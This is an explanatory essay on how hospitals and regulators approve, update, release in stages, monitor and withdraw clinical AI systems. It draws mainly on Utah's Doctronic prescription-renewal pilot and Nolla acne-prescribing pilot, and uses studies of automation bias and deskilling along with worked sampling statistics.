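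The guide, by design, leaves each practice to decide how much risk is acceptable. A committee could complete all five parts and still have no rule for rejecting a system, so the hospital has to set its own pass mark before it sees the answers. It should then run the system silently on consecutive patients.

Small clinics will struggle with that test. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 people a year, 20 of whom have the disease, and the system finds 18 of them. Measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the clinic can't tell an excellent system from one that misses nearly a third of cases. It can measure the false alarm rate much more precisely. If the system wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy people, the rate is 10%, with an interval of roughly 8% to 12%.

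Price also notes that many smaller hospitals lack the staff to test systems locally, so they fall back on their clinicians. These hospitals could pool their cases with similar hospitals and use their own data mainly to check false alarms and rejected images. For the longer term, Price proposes testing systems on the assumption that clinicians will provide little oversight, and having experts audit random samples afterwards. That would suit clinics with few specialists, but it would require stronger evidence before release than most products now have.

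Some large hospitals build their own systems, so they are both the developer and the local approver. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Until such rules exist, these hospitals can at least bar the team that built a system from voting on its use.

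The hospital's signed record should name the version, the departments, the permitted users and the person who can switch the system off. It should also have an expiry date, so that continued use requires a new decision.

### When the model is updated

An approval is based on tests of a particular version, and a new version with a better average score is not necessarily safer. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. An update corrects 60 of those errors and makes 40 new ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If most of the new errors are missed melanomas, the hospital has a worse system. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on two of the small models that read X-ray reports.

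In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* examined 69 AI products for detecting, diagnosing or prioritising disease that the FDA had authorised by June 2022. Eight were improved versions of earlier products, submitted under the same name. Repeating the process for every improvement protects patients from untested changes, but it can leave them with an older and less accurate version for months.

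The FDA addresses this problem with a predetermined change control plan. The developer submits the plan with the original application, and the agency reviews both together. The plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the developer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. After authorisation, the developer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the intended use stays within the authorised limits.

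For an eye-screening system, the plan might allow retraining for a new camera. It could require a test on new photographs from patients who were not in the training data, with the lower confidence limit for sensitivity above 80%. If the retrained version falls short, the developer cannot release it under the plan. Adding glaucoma to the diagnoses would need a new submission, because the FDA never reviewed the system for that purpose. The plan should also require the developer to compare each update with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not just the previous one.

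Planning for updates is harder when a product is built on another company's language model. If that company changes the model, the developer may not know what changed, and tests of the old version lose much of their value. The developer should obtain a fixed version, or at least a contractual right to advance notice and time for retesting. The FDA does not review update plans for software outside its definition of a device, so the hospital's contract may be the only control on updates to that software.

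The hospital can keep a few hundred of its own cases, with confirmed diagnoses, and test every update on them before staff see it. These cases should include dangerous conditions that the system could miss while still scoring well on average, and the developer should never receive the cases for training. If the update changes the system's risk scores, the hospital also has to reset its alert threshold. The old version should stay in use until the new one passes, unless the update fixes a known danger.

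## Releasing a system in stages and supervising it in use

Once a system is approved, somebody has to decide how closely clinicians will supervise it. Early in a staged release, a clinician checks every case and can stop a mistake, so the patient usually suffers no more than a delay. Each later stage saves clinicians more time but lets more mistakes through.

Utah has published unusually detailed plans for staged release and supervision. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the licensing authorities to set aside a state rule for one company, initially for up to 12 months, so that an AI system may do work reserved for clinicians. In one pilot, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, which is not diagnosis. In another, by contrast, Nolla Health's system assesses people with acne and issues their first prescription.

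### Doctronic's three phases

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the request to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

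The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed with the company in October 2025 sets out three phases. The last column assumes one renewal per patient and a true error rate of 0.5%.

| Phase | What physicians check | When | Chance that the checked cases contain no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Every decision for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | 29% |
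| Two | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | Under 1% |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards | Depends on the number of renewals |

Phase two would probably reveal a problem that phase one had missed, but only after some patients had received the wrong prescription. The harm to them depends on how soon the physician reviews their files, and the agreement sets no deadline for these reviews. A physician who reads a file the next morning can phone the patient before much harm is done, but after a month the patient may have taken a third of a 90-day supply.

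Doctronic has described a weaker second phase, in which it will sample 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare. That would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000. At the same error rate, the chance of finding no error would rise from under 1% to 61%. The signed text should settle which version is correct, but hospitals can learn from the discrepancy that reviewers should work from the contract rather than from a presentation about it.

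The agreement sets no numerical thresholds for moving between phases, whereas Legion Health's agreement allows a move only if physicians have agreed with the AI in more than 98%, and then more than 99%, of cases.

The state has since changed the condition for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, and each move still needs the office's approval. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of cholesterol and blood pressure tablets could have moved antidepressants and blood thinners out of phase one too. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, moving them all out of phase one will take at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. A rarely requested class may stay under full review permanently, which is sensible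 because there will be little evidence about it. One drawback is that the new rule counts prescriptions, whereas the signed agreement counted patients, so repeat requests from one person can now count toward the 250.

The state also took two drugs off the list: butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Shortening the list is a useful option between leaving a system alone and shutting it down.

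### Doctronic's first results

In the early data already described, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the rest, and the company's physicians accepted 91% of the recommended renewals.

In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received two monthly reports and had not heard of a serious safety incident from the company or the public. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. There was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because the office and the company had agreed to collect safety figures first. Patients and pharmacists had mentioned advantages such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

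A lack of reported serious incidents does not show that none occurred. Someone whose kidneys are slowly failing may never connect this with a blood pressure tablet that should have been changed, and so would not report it. The company would have to contact patients or obtain their later medical records to find such cases.

The pilot was still in phase one at the time of that update. No announcement of a move to phase two seems to have followed, and the original 12 months ended in October 2026. That period began when the parties signed, so part of it had passed before the first patient could use the system. Nolla's 12 months began only when its service opened, which is better for a trial that needs time to collect cases.

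### Nolla: assessing acne and prescribing for the first time

A system that issues a first prescription has to determine what is wrong, how bad it is and whether treatment is safe, with no earlier clinician's decision to rely on. Utah has therefore kept Nolla's task narrow. According to the state, Nolla treats only adults with milder acne and prescribes only creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules, called hard stops, block or escalate the case of anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the drugs unsafe. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour.

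ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages quite differently from the state.

| | The state's account of pilots like Nolla's | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| Before a prescription goes out | Two independent physicians approve every one | A physician approves every one for 100 patients |
| Condition for moving on | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop across hundreds of cases | None given |
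| Second stage | Weekly reviews afterwards | Daily reviews afterwards, covering 500 patients |
| Third stage | Monthly audit of at least 10% of cases | Weekly review of a sample |

These differences affect safety because a second physician can catch what the first one missed, and a daily review finds an unsafe prescription sooner than a weekly one. The state's version is a general summary. The binding terms are in the safety protocol attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), so that protocol is the better source for anyone who wants to copy the design.

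With two reviewers, the 95% mark also needs a rule for counting agreement. Suppose each physician agrees with the AI in 97% of cases and their disagreements are unrelated. The system scores 97% and passes if each verdict counts separately, but it scores about 94% (0.97 × 0.97) and fails if both physicians must agree with the AI for a case to count. Two reviewers can also show how often physicians agree with each other, as long as they decide separately and, in at least some cases, without seeing the AI's choice.

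Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If the true rate is 96%, the system has about an 85% chance of reaching the 95% mark on 300 cases. The mark is lower than Legion's, which is defensible because several creams may suit the same face and the wrong one will usually cause irritation or do nothing, while a mistaken renewal of a psychiatric drug can be serious. A missed pregnancy would matter far more than a debatable choice of cream, so the separate rule on hard stops protects patients better than the agreement rate does. That rule works only if enough of the test cases contain a reason to stop, and a test on 300 healthy young adults would give the state almost no evidence of whether the system stops when it should.

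The pilot may also fall under FDA rules, because the system uses photographs of the face and software that analyses medical images normally remains a device under those rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system needed the FDA's permission and, if so, whether it had that permission before the pilot began. Utah can waive only its own rules. The state correctly says its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact, but that does not establish whether the system needed permission or had it.

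### The dispute over Doctronic

In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check whether the drug still works, whether the dose is right, and whether side effects or new medicines have made it unsafe. Without that check, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board also objected that it had not been consulted before the state signed. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, the company replied that it was following the process as designed, with a physician overseeing every prescription in the first phase.

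The Utah Department of Commerce made the same point in its April 21 answer and did not suspend the pilot. It called each agreement a controlled test and said the state had no stake in any company's success.

The state has the better argument about phase one. A physician was approving every renewal, so the immediate risk was close to that of an ordinary online refill service. But that argument no longer applies once phase two begins, and the board objected mainly to what the program is meant to become. The board was right about consultation, because a regulator that wants to know whether a refill can safely go without a physician should ask the people who license physicians before it signs.

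It is harder to agree on what to compare the system with. A questionnaire is clearly worse than a visit in which a doctor measures the patient's blood pressure and orders a blood test. But Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. A careful questionnaire may well be better than a hurried signature or a patient running out of tablets. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) took up one part of this question by considering whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. It weighs the record's advantages against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a drug.

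The agreement partly addresses the board's fear that treatment could continue for years without an examination. It limits how many times a patient can refill each drug before seeing a clinician in person or by video. The protection this gives depends on the refill limit and on what happens at the visit, since a video call cannot replace a blood test.

The board's protest changed the program but did not stop it. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state, and outside evaluators will vet new proposals. In slides for the board, the State of Utah also lists outside checks on the data Doctronic reports and better requirements for health records and continuity of care.

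The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, has raised a different objection, that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, similarly argues that agreement shows compliance with a protocol but cannot prove that automated refills prevent harm from drugs over time.

Suppose 1,000 people ask to renew a blood pressure drug, and 10 of them have developed kidney trouble that has no symptoms yet. All 1,000 give reassuring answers. The AI recommends renewal for everyone, and a physician who reads the same answers agrees in all 1,000 cases. As a result, 10 people receive a drug that a blood test might have ruled out. A second or third physician reading the same file would not help, because the answers show no sign of the kidney trouble.

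This objection is correct, but agreement is still useful because low agreement on simple renewals would be a good reason to stop early. For the later stages, the state should also ask for results that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the file, such as overdue blood tests, emergency visits and hospital admissions in the following months. These should be compared with results for similar patients whose drugs were renewed in the usual way.

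### Can a physician's approval catch the mistakes?

Both pilots start with a physician approving every case, and many hospitals intend to use diagnostic AI that way permanently. An article in the *BMJ* in May 2026 argued that this safeguard rests on a fragile assumption, that the physician will notice when the system is wrong. The better the system gets, the less practice the physician has at noticing errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, a physician who reviews 40 cases a day sees about one error per working week, and it is natural to start skimming after hundreds of correct answers.

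Poor reviewing can also make a system look ready for less reviewing. If the system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers object only to errors, they should object to 2% of its decisions. Each error they miss lowers that rate and makes the system look more accurate than it is.

| | Alert reviewer | Deferential reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 20% |
| Errors that reach patients | 4 | 16 |
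| Recorded agreement | 98.4% | 99.6% |

The deferential reviewer lets through four times as many errors, yet with that reviewer's figure the system would pass a 99% threshold and move to the next stage. Staged release is meant to end the dependence on reviewers approving each case, but the decision to move to the next stage still depends on the same reviewers.

#### Experiments on automation bias

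*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, measured how much a wrong suggestion can influence an expert. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
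| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The more experienced groups did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of those cases right. When the suggestion was good, all three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that looked only at overall results from a month of mostly good suggestions therefore could not tell which of its reviewers would catch an error.

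Training physicians to evaluate AI output may not stop them from following bad advice. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. They averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows the harm done by bad advice but not the net effect of having the tool.

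Both experiments included far more errors than a good system makes, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Real responsibility may make doctors more careful, but the rarity of real errors probably makes them less careful, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. Doctors who used Prof. Valmed in the ALLIANCE trial showed a bias in the same direction, but a hospital should test its own staff before applying these percentages to them.

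#### Loss of skill

A reviewer who seldom does the work unaided may also get worse at it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

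Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and other explanations are possible. The study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The findings are a warning, but a randomised study is needed to confirm them.

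Doctors need to keep their diagnostic skills if their job is to catch an AI tool's mistakes or take over when it fails. For some other tasks, losing skill doesn't matter if the tool is always available, just as few people mind being slower at long division. Trainees who have only ever approved an AI's choices may never learn to make those choices themselves, while a dermatologist who has treated acne for 20 years may forget only a little.

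#### Making approval work better

Imperfect human review is arguably better than none. In AMIE's Boston study, supervising physicians corrected or added to several chats, twice on matters that could have been emergencies. The experiments tested reviewers who saw the AI's answer before judging the case themselves, and a hospital can reverse that order.

Clinicians can decide a sample of cases, perhaps one in twenty, before they see the system's answer, as when checking training answers. In clinical use, this also keeps them in practice. The hospital can also insert cases with known errors, after making sure that no pharmacy or patient will receive the results. If reviewers catch the errors in 40 of 50 such cases, their true detection rate is probably between about 69% and 91%.

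A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. Two people who see the same confident recommendation tend to miss the same errors, and each may check less carefully because the other is checking too.

A physician's name on a prescription does not prove that a physician checked it either. Utah requires every AI-issued prescription in these pilots to name a licensed physician as the prescriber, and the state says that its licensing standards for the responsible professionals have not changed. Yet in the signed Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against physicians whose only role is to be named on renewals the AI has authorised, and who have no direct contact with the patient. This seems reasonable, since those physicians did not make the decision, but it means that the named physician in the later phases may have neither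 looked at the case nor risked their licence on it. Patients can still sue, so the company still has a reason to be careful.

W. Nicholson Price proposes testing systems on the assumption that clinicians will provide little oversight, which makes sense for any system that will run at high volume. A system is not ready if the evidence for it is good enough only when a tired physician catches four out of five errors.

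### What a monthly sample can detect

In the last stage, a clinic usually checks a fixed number or share of cases each month. If the system's true error rate is 0.5% and the clinic checks 100 random cases, the chance of finding no error is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The table compares this with the chance for a system whose error rate has tripled to 1.5%.

| Cases checked | No error found at 0.5% | No error found at 1.5% |
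|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 61% | 22% |
| 200 | 37% | 5% |
| 600 | 5% | Almost never |

A system that makes one error in 200 cases will probably get through a month of 100 cases without an error. If its error rate triples, about one month in five will still be error-free. At the original rate, a clinic needs about 600 cases, or half a year at this pace, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

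These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they notice only 60% of them, a true error rate of 0.5% looks like 0.3%, and reviewers find no errors in 74% of months.

Rules based on a percentage are weakest when a service is small. A 10% sample of 200 cases is 20 cases, which will nearly always look fine. In a large service, the sample finds errors but misses most of them. If a month has 2,000 cases and about 10 errors, a 5% sample is 100 cases and contains 0.5 errors on average. A better rule would also set a minimum, for example 10% of cases or 200 cases, whichever is larger, and all cases if there are fewer than 200.

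#### Sampling where errors are likely

Checking risky cases more often can improve error detection without extra work. Suppose a tenth of patients take a drug that is easy to get wrong, and the system errs on 4% of them but on only about 0.11% of other patients, for an overall error rate of 0.5%. A random sample of 100 patients has a 61% chance of containing no errors, while a sample of 100 patients taking the drug has only about a 2% chance (0.96¹⁰⁰).

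If a clinic checks only cases from high-risk groups, it has to know in advance where the risk is, and the results no longer describe patients in general. It is therefore best to check some cases chosen at random and some from groups in which a mistake is more likely or would do more harm.

#### Choosing an alarm level

Suppose the clinic reacts whenever a month's 100 cases contain two or more errors. If the error rate is still 0.5%, this happens by chance in 9% of months, or about once a year. If it has risen to 1.5%, this happens in 44% of months, so the clinic would usually notice within two or three months.

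Waiting for three months' results and reacting to four or more errors in 300 cases would reduce false alarms to about 6.5% of quarters. But it would catch the tripled error rate in only 66% of quarters, and patients would be exposed to the extra errors for longer. For a system that can do serious harm, the monthly rule is better, as long as the first response to an alarm is to check more cases rather than switch the system off.

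### What to watch besides the sample

Errors are rare, so checking a sample of cases for them is a slow way to detect a change in a system. Tracking common events can reveal a change much sooner. If a system normally escalates 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did at first, a month with 1,000 requests is enough to measure that rate to within about 3 percentage points, so a drop to 22% would be clear from that month's data.

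The drop in the escalation rate would not show whether the system had improved. Doctronic's physicians thought 31% of its escalations were unnecessary, and eliminating only those would lower the rate from 28% to about 19%. The same drop could also mean the system had stopped noticing warning signs. A clinician can check which happened by reading recent cases that the system handled alone but would have escalated a few months earlier. Utah says its agreements give companies nothing to gain from escalating less, which is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's benchmark for the share of requests the AI approves.

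It also matters who asks for the escalation. Pharmacists in the Doctronic pilot know when a renewal comes from an AI, and they can send it to a physician. Unlike the company's reviewers, they do not work for Doctronic and may know the patient. A rise in their objections to one drug deserves attention even if the monthly sample shows no problems. Patients who ask for a human may be worried or may have found the questions confusing, so the clinic should record the reason if they give one.

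Complaints arrive late, and people with little time, little English or little trust in the system are less likely to send them. Calling a random group of patients two weeks later, as the researchers in Nairobi did, reaches some of those who would never complain. To detect harms that develop slowly, the clinic needs test results and hospital records from months afterwards.

A change in the mix of patients can raise the error rate of an unchanged system. Suppose the system errs on 0.2% of people under 65 and 1.4% of older people. If a quarter of the patients are older, the overall rate is 0.5%. If a retirement home signs up and the older share reaches half, the rate rises to 0.8%. A monthly table of patients' ages, languages, illnesses and number of medicines would show the shift, and the clinic could return the older group to full review before the extra errors appeared in any sample. For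 an image classifier, the table should also include the camera used and the share of photographs rejected.

The clinic should monitor its reviewers as well. If the median review shrinks from three minutes to 40 seconds, or if one physician has not objected to anything for two months, the agreement rate no longer means much. The clinic should also record the software version with every figure, so that a change after an update is easy to spot.

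### When to pull a system back

The conditions for stopping are easier to write before anyone depends on the system. By the time a problem appears, the company has customers, the clinic has rearranged its staff, and each error has a plausible explanation.

Either Utah or the company can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. In pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. Any of these events triggers an immediate pause, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. A company that merely misses a benchmark stays in its current stage.

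The response should fit the signal:

| Signal | First response |
|---|---|
| More errors in the sample than the alarm level | Check a larger sample within days |
| Errors concentrated in one drug, disease or patient group | Return that group to full review or remove it |
| A missed hard stop | Pause unsupervised use, because a fixed rule should not fail |
| Serious harm that the system may have caused | Pause, report and look for similar cases |
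| Loss of the data needed for monitoring | Return to full review until they are back |

A paused system should be withdrawn if nobody can find the cause of the problem, if a repaired version fails its tests, or if reviewing takes more effort than the system saves. A system should also be withdrawn if it has run for a year without showing any benefit, because even a small risk is then hard to justify.

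Returning to full review requires staff. If a service handles 1,000 cases a month and each takes five minutes to review, that is about 83 hours of work a month. A clinic that has already let go the physicians who did this work has no practical way to resume it, and will be tempted to explain the alarm away. Clinics should keep enough trained staff on call to take over, and rehearse the switch once before relying on it.

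Withdrawing the software can also hurt patients. Someone whose blood pressure tablets run out on Friday needs a renewal whether or not the software is under investigation. The clinic should therefore include in its withdrawal plan who will take over open requests and how patients will be told. It must also search past cases for the same error and contact those affected, because switching the system off doesn't help patients already taking the wrong drug.
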